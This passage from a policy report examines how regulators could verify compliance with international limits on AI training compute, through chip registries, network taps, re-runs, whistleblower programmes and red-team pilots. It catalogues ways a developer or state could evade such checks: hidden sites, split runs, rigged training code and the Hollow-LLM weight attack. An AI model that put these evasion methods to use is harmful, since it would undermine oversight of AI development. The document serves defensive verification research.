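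Daily wipes would greatly reduce the size of any secret training run. In the example with 10,000 chips, they would split the 7.8 × 10^24 unexplained operations into 90 pieces of about 9 × 10^22, and each run would have to start again from nothing. If a wipe took ten minutes, the chips would lose 0.7% of their working time.

However, samdorey expects that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe, and on a large cluster this could be enough to hold a secret model. The 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up only 1.1 GB per server when spread over 12,500 servers, and the weights alone would need 160 MB. The developer could also copy the secret model to a disk before the wipe. The regulator can't have the disks wiped if they hold the training transcript, so it would need to check that everything on them matches a commitment.

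### Declared jobs that are larger than they should be

Compute accounting fails if the developer overstates the work it did, for instance by counting one job twice or declaring calculations it skipped. If 20% of the 3.1 × 10^25 declared operations never happened, the chips had time for about 6 × 10^24 undeclared ones, and re-running samples won't reveal this.

Baker and colleagues suggest searching for identical or nearly identical jobs, and requiring developers to store results that they will need again. They also suggest having a compiler and an AI model search the code for calculations that don't affect the result. The regulator could also compare a model's performance with the performance its declared training compute would normally achieve. A model that performs much worse than expected might have had less training than the developer claims.

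Some customers use AI chips for work other than AI, such as simulating the weather or screening possible drugs. The regulator can check a simulation by re-running it between two saved states, much as it would check training. For a drug search, it can repeat the analysis of a few randomly chosen molecules. Cryptocurrency mining is even easier to check, since anyone can verify the output quickly without repeating the work. For other programs, the regulator might ask the customer to use ordinary CPUs. It can also consider whether a claim is plausible, and would have reason to question an AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing time on weather simulations.

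### Small runs that add up to a large one

A developer could declare every job honestly and still get around a limit by dividing a large run into smaller ones. Ten runs of 9 × 10^24 operations are each below the EU's threshold, but if each starts from the previous run's weights, the final model has had 9 × 10^25 operations of training. The regulator can follow the hashes of the weights from one certificate to the next and add up the compute. It should also consider counting the compute used by models that generate training data, since this may become a growing part of the total.

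The pieces can also run at the same time in different places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so an exemption for small data centres could become a loophole. If a developer has five data centres, each with 8 × 10^24 unexplained operations, it may be able to combine them into a run of 4 × 10^25. The regulator therefore has to add up the unexplained operations across all of a developer's sites and, under a treaty, across all of a country's sites.

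### Finding a site that nobody declared

Cryptography can't reveal a hidden data centre, because it can only check data that somebody presents. A chip that never signs or sends anything leaves no gap in the records unless the regulator has a separate list that includes the chip.

A chip registry would give the verifier a list of chips to account for. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory, then check where they are until their owners destroy them. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. If the country has moved only 1,000 chips, the chance is 26%.

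*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and a developer could spread its chips over many buildings. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. In future, a chip might prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's message must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. But if the owner extracted the chip's signing key, another device could answer in its place.

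A registry doesn't cover chips that were sold before it began and never traced, or chips from a secret factory. To find these, a verifier needs other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several that don't require the suspected country's permission, along with ways to evade them.

| Evidence | What it might reveal | How a country might evade it |
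|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment, deliveries of hardware, waste heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity data | A large power supply with no other explanation | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More imported chips than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of specialised hardware | Buy through shell companies |
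| Whistleblowers | A secret site or project | Keep the project small and strictly secret |

At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 B200s would give off 12 megawatts of heat, not counting the rest of the equipment. That heat should be visible in infrared images unless the owner hides it. But an ordinary factory might also produce that much heat, so images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images this way.

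A secret project's staff may be harder to hide than its heat. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. AI systems that take over engineering work could also reduce the number of people the project needs.

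A government that is breaking an agreement may monitor its employees' phones and computers, so an anonymous website isn't enough to protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so a long conversation wouldn't give anyone away. In a supervised room, the employee could use a computer to read the developer's declarations about their own work, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. An engineer might not know about a secret project but could notice that a job used far fewer chips than the developer declared.

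Interviews could also expose people who don't intend to reveal anything, if their accounts contradict each other. Intelligence agencies don't need the suspected country's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them.

### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each a set of similar methods that could, if it worked fully, verify both the declared work and that no undeclared work took place.

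| Layer | Evidence about known chips | Evidence about hidden sites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Certificates and logs | Chips that refuse to run without approval | Flaws in the chips, untrusted makers |
| Network taps | Traffic that should match the declared work | Chip tracking or tamper-proof servers | The most complete taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Total work, compared with re-run samples | Chip tracking or tamper-proof servers | Imprecise estimates of utilisation |
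| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff, builders and suppliers | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | The same, plus satellites | Good secrecy, and evidence that others can't check |

They describe the layers as "largely independent". If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six together would catch it 98% of the time. But if the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely mainly on people, the chance would be only 75%.

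The layers share some weaknesses. Taps and power meters both need a trusted cluster to analyse their evidence, so someone who corrupted that cluster could defeat both. Neither finds hidden sites directly, so both depend on chip tracking or server sealing for that. Chips that run only with approval are a partial answer, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, because the verifier must first find the chip factories and deal with older chips that lack the feature. A team of 30 loyal people could evade whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all at once.

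However, defeating a technical layer takes people, and any of them might talk. To alter its chips secretly, a state would need hardware experts to find a method and technicians to carry it out. Technical evidence is therefore worth combining with evidence from staff, even if neither is reliable alone. For hidden sites, the six layers are worth much less than six separate checks, and at present nearly all the evidence would come from inspections, intelligence and people.

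### How much doubt can the parties accept?

Any combination of these methods would leave some chance of a hidden violation, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. An article in War on the Rocks (August 2026) compares this with negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could live with, rather than scientific calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

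The same would be true of compute accounting. Engineers can tell a government that 8 × 10^24 operations remain unexplained, but not whether that is acceptable. That depends on what a rival could do with a model trained with that much compute, which may change as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute.

A government that wants more certainty has to ask for more information, and the article's main argument is that giving this information can be dangerous. Chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic help show whether a training run stayed below a limit, but they also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could analyse the stored reports again years later with better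 AI. Better analysis therefore makes cheating easier to detect but compliance riskier. Domestic opponents can also use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. One scheme they propose combines simple verification devices in every data centre with a jointly verified data centre, where programs check the evidence without revealing it.

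That scheme is meant to solve the problem that the *War on the Rocks* article describes by letting the verifier learn the result of a check and little else. The article calls this "filterability" and says it is still conjecture whether it would work against a state. Re-running a training segment seems well suited to it, because the trusted cluster can report only whether the results match. But an inspector who visits a site to count chips unavoidably learns its location and rough size. States have accepted comparable disclosures before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

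Giving inspectors more access can also make up for immature technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that unapproved training runs would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked alongside staff and could question them. This may well be true of a data centre they can enter, but they would still need a reason to visit an undeclared building, and their presence would reveal much more than a power meter does.

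The parties can keep routine checks fairly limited if they agree in advance how to respond to suspicious results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first request clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those used in arms control. The verifier could then inspect more chips or interview more people at the suspect site. If doubts remained, it could ask to see information the developer would normally keep secret, or demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation. This way, the developer would have to reveal its most sensitive information only when the verifier had a specific reason to ask for it. An honest developer would also have an incentive to keep good records, since gaps could lead to a much more intrusive inspection.

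## Which research would make this workable?

Baker and colleagues list eleven research and construction tasks that remain before states could rely on verification. They chose problems that were hard, important and neglected, and left out technology that governments could easily abuse, such as better lie detectors. When they wrote the list in early 2025, most of these problems were getting little or no attention.

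One reason is that security researchers usually assume at least one party is trustworthy. A bank that doubts its cloud provider, for example, can still trust the chip maker. Under a treaty, the chip's designer, the factory, the cloud company and the user may all be working for one government against the verifier. Many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally study. But a treaty can also allow things a bank can't do, such as sending inspectors into the building.

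Researchers can start some of the tasks on chips that companies already own, while others need new devices around the chips or changes to the chips themselves.

### Work that can start on present chips

Compute accounting requires estimating how long each declared job would take an efficient developer. Baker and colleagues call this workload modelling, which means predicting how fast a job will run and how much power it will draw, given the program and a description of the cluster. To test such a model, one team could predict the speed and power draw of jobs it had never seen running, and a second team could run the jobs and publish the errors. The second team could then add hidden jobs and try to keep the readings within the model's normal error.

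AI companies probably do some of this modelling privately to get more out of their chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo lists power analysis among its current projects. But published results fall far short of what a regulator needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from readings of power, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against developers who disguise their jobs, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of job, but compute accounting also needs a precise figure for utilisation.

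Research is also needed on detecting code and data that a developer has written to pass a re-run dishonestly. One team could write 100 training programs, half of them with a trick such as copying finished weights out of the data, and a second team could try to pick out the rigged ones. The trick can also be in the weights. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a developer chooses weights that reduce a large model's computation to that of a much smaller one. The developer can still produce a valid proof that the large model ran, and might use the attack to overstate its declared work.

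Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of inspector for such tests. A fixed program releases only what both sides have agreed to, but its programmers have to foresee every trick. A human can follow up on something odd, but remembers what he saw. An AI agent can also follow up, and the parties can wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when agents would be reliable enough. Agents have since become much better at research and programming, but a dishonest developer could practise on a copy of the agent until a trick worked. The contest should therefore let the rigging team practise on a copy too.

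Work on the system software protocol for spotting disguised jobs can also start now, since current chips can already attest to their system software. A suitable place to test it might be the adversarial testbed that the startup Lucid Computing is running on racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo, a government funds the testbed's red team, which tries to defeat the system. The red team has authority over the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

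For mathematical proofs, Xia and colleagues expect the nearest gains to come from better software on existing GPUs and from shared benchmarks. Proofs of training are still very slow. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a fine-tuning step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running it, depending on the length of the text. VeriLoRA's developers reported a factor of 1,000. One longer-term way to make proofs faster is to train and run models in whole numbers, so that the normal computation also produces most of the data for the proof. Small language models keep nearly the same output with 12-bit whole numbers, but it is not yet known whether large models would train well that way.

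### Work that needs new devices

A network tap is useful only if someone can interpret the traffic it records. Baker and colleagues therefore list tap analysis as a separate task. The analysis must confirm, from the data that chips exchanged, including the programs they received, that the cluster ran only the declared job. Researchers can begin with traffic from ordinary network equipment, before anyone has built a tap that rival states would accept. They should probably start that early, because the analysis will show which cables the taps must cover and how much they must record.

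Amodo is building the most relevant pilot on a rack of H200 GPUs. It combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical check on a model's output. Amodo is also working on tap design, packet hashing and memory wipes. A good test would measure whether the taps keep up at full speed, how often legitimate traffic fails to match, and how much data an attacker can get past the taps.

Xia and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, a network card that commits to the arrays of numbers passing between chips. A zero-knowledge proof could then refer to the same commitments, which would connect the proof to a computation on particular machines. They know of no published design for such a card. A 2026 blueprint for verifying frontier training, by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, also relies on observing traffic between servers. It lists taps that run at full network speed as an open problem.

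Trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures need physical tests. For a cluster, each side could try to smuggle a file out while the other guarded the room. For an enclosure, the most useful result would be the cost of opening one without leaving a trace, after the attackers had practised on a few dozen copies. Petrie and Aarne couldn't estimate that cost.

### Work that waits for new chips

Three tasks on the list concern the chips: matching a manufactured chip to its published design, developing open and thoroughly tested security features, and persuading chip makers to adopt them. To test the matching, a factory could secretly alter a few chips in a batch. Inspectors would then remove the layers of a random sample, scan them and try to find the changes. Researchers could practise on small, old chips, but success there might not carry over to an H100.

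Checking that chips match their designs matters most when the evidence comes from the developer's chips, because the verifier can choose who supplies its own equipment.

Metering built into AI chips also exists only as designs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has manufactured either of the two leading designs or tested one against physical attack. One of them spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Experience with smartcards suggests that 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget once designers add defences against attacks that measure power use or deliberately cause voltage faults.

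### What the readiness ratings measure

Ansari wrote both 2026 feasibility taxonomies, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Beyond Training*. Each rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table compares the hardware ratings with the tasks that Baker and colleagues describe.

| Research task | Closest mechanism in the hardware taxonomy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Workload modelling | Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
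| System software protocol | Attesting to a job in a TEE | Requires R&D |
| Code and data checks | Proof of training by re-running samples | Requires R&D |
| Tap analysis | flexHEG, which also inspects a chip's traffic | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-proof enclosures | flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Matching chips to designs | None | Not rated |

The taxonomy has no separate entry for an ordinary network tap, although taps are central to the plans for existing data centres. It also has no entry for checking manufactured chips, even though Ansari considers backdoors inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on single chips.

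Some ratings also need updating. Ansari rates job attestation in TEEs as requiring research, partly because confidential GPUs "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads". Companies have since tested eight-GPU confidential modes on Hopper and Blackwell. The rating may still be right for a frontier training run, which involves thousands of servers, but it is too pessimistic for a job that fits on one server.

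The high ratings in *Beyond Training* can also mislead, because Ansari counts a mechanism as deployable if its basic technology is in commercial use, even if the mechanism would fail against a dishonest developer. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was more cautious about the other two, both verification methods.

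### A pilot with 64 GPUs

The clearest proposal for government-scale testing is the "grand challenge" in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Several teams would each receive a cluster of less than one megawatt and sign mock agreements about how to use it. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement undetected, or by proving that another team had broken one.

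In a smaller pilot, the prover could run eight servers, with 64 GPUs in total, that are allowed only to serve one approved model. The GPUs would cost about $1.9 million at $30,000 each. The verifier would collect attestation reports, meter each server's power, tap every outgoing cable, and re-run 300 randomly chosen replies a day on a ninth server.

The pilot lasts 120 days. A red team controls the prover's servers and has to cheat on 60 of those days, which the organisers choose in secret. On 20 of them it sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, on 20 it trains a model using spare server time, and on 20 it tries to smuggle out a gigabyte of data. The verifier doesn't know how many days the organisers chose. A state could study the system at leisure, so the red team gets the full design, physical access and three months to practise on a copy.

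A second red team works on the verifier's side and tests whether the system leaks the developer's secret weights. A system that did would be no use to a developer, even if it caught every cheat. The organisers put a file of random numbers on the prover's servers to stand in for the weights, and the team tries to extract it through the taps or the re-runs.

Suppose the verifier catches all n attempts. The lowest detection rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is then:

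```
lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

n = 20     86%
n = 60     95%
```

So even a perfect result would support a claimed detection rate of only 86% for each type of cheating. The calculation also treats the attempts as a random sample of possible attacks, but a state might think of one that is harder to detect. If there were no false alarms on the 60 honest days, the true rate could still be about 5% a day, or four to five false alarms in a 90-day run.

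The organisers should publish at least these numbers:

| Result | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Attempts and detections for each type of cheating | How far to trust each kind of evidence |
| False alarms, with their causes | How many investigations an honest developer would face |
| Largest undeclared job that the verifier missed | How low a treaty could set its limit |
| Unexplained data leaving the servers each day | Whether a developer could smuggle out weights |
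| Output lost, equipment costs and hours of staff time | Whether developers could afford the system |
| Red team's time and spending on each success | Whether a state could repeat the attack on thousands of servers |
| Amount of the planted file that the verifier's side extracted | Whether developers could safely accept the system |

For example, suppose the largest missed job used 2% of the cluster's capacity. If the same share went unnoticed on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, the missed work would total about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60% of the EU's threshold. The share could well differ on a large cluster, so this estimate would be a starting point for a larger test.

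Serving a model is a sensible first pilot because little traffic leaves the servers. In the LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's system overview, one commenter recommends starting with serving and auditing finished models until training can be verified. A training pilot would need more servers, since exchanging gradients between them is one of the main difficulties. The Institute for Progress wants a series of pilots to lead to a complete verifiable data centre, with intelligence agencies among the attackers.

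### Estimates of the time needed

Published estimates of how long this would take differ partly because some are for a working prototype, which might take two years, and others are for replacing most of the world's AI chips, which takes much longer.

| Source | What would be ready | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chips that save snapshots of weights | 1 to 5 years | Possibly on existing chips |
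| *Beyond Training*, "near-term" | Methods whose basic technology exists | 2 to 3 years | Engineers integrate and enlarge them |
| *Beyond Training*, "requires R&D" | Methods that lack key components | 5 to 10 years | Researchers supply the missing parts |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification of rules on data-centre computation | A few years | States make a serious effort |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Widespread chips with built-in mechanisms | 5.5 to 8 years | Leading chip makers do the work |

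None of these estimates comes from a completed project, and Scher (2025) describes those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as rough. The estimate from Harack and colleagues is the most important for a treaty because it covers the whole problem. They made it in July 2025, but the few years they estimated should be counted from when governments begin a serious effort, which may not have happened yet. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, and called even that count optimistic.

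If chip makers began in late 2026 and took the 5.5 to 8 years in the last row, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that this might be too late. Governments can impose new chip designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and developers can be monitored only while large training runs need large data centres. These conditions fade by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

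AI companies expect to need rules sooner. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic estimate that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. No new generation of chips could be widespread by then, so an agreement reached that early would have to rely on inspectors, intelligence agencies, existing security features and whatever external devices were ready.

### Where should the money go first?

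Ansari considers chip research among the most urgent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names four priorities: metering on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, and licences that the hardware enforces. It argues that these matter most for treaties and take longest, so starting late could mean missing the period when governments can still require them.

Cankaya argues against relying on jointly trusted processors, which suggests using external devices instead. Xia and colleagues favour mathematical proofs and want chip designers to work on reducing the computational overhead.

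Faster hardware may speed up whole proofs less than it speeds up individual steps. Chimera, one of 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, made the sumcheck part of a proof about eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster, because other steps became the bottleneck. Only three of the 20 designs came with tests on neural networks, and those networks were of an older type than today's language models. Proof methods also change so quickly that a specialised chip could be out of date before it went on sale.

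External devices seem the best first investment, because a pilot could show within months whether they work. Early chip research should run alongside the pilot, since open designs and small prototypes cost far less than a new generation of AI chips. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots, having world-class red teams attack them, and only then paying for manufacture. Proofs of a model's answers have a commercial use, as FlashProve and Sable show, so companies may fund much of that work. Public money would make more difference for tap analysis and chip inspection, which few customers have a reason to buy.

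Published funding for this research is small so far. Baker and colleagues found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, and that Longview Philanthropy expected to give another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, not all of them for verification. Together, these sums are less than 0.5% of the $3 billion that the developer's 100,000 GPUs would cost. The funders also favoured hardware near or inside the chip before anyone had run a public contest between the approaches.

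People in the field have begun to organise. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a meeting of about 40 people, initiated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, to draw up research roadmaps. Funders also attended the larger workshop in San Francisco in May 2026, according to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026).

### The July letter and the proposals that followed

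In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324 and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

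Amodo reads that request as a call for verification technology, though it doesn't include the word "verification". This reading is reasonable because companies and countries are unlikely to slow down together if they can't check on each other. But the government could also answer the request with research on safety tests or reporting rules.

The Institute for Progress turned the request into specific proposals nine days later. Its main proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, led jointly by companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set goals and deadlines, give grants and run the grand challenge. It would also arrange shared hardware for testing, because a single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.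 Smaller prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as identifying a job from power readings or speeding up cryptographic proofs.

The institute also wants the defence research agency DARPA to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. It cites Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. It also proposes that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The institute recommends that US intelligence agencies start developing their own ways to find foreign data centres and work out what they are being used for, in case an agreement comes before the technology is ready.
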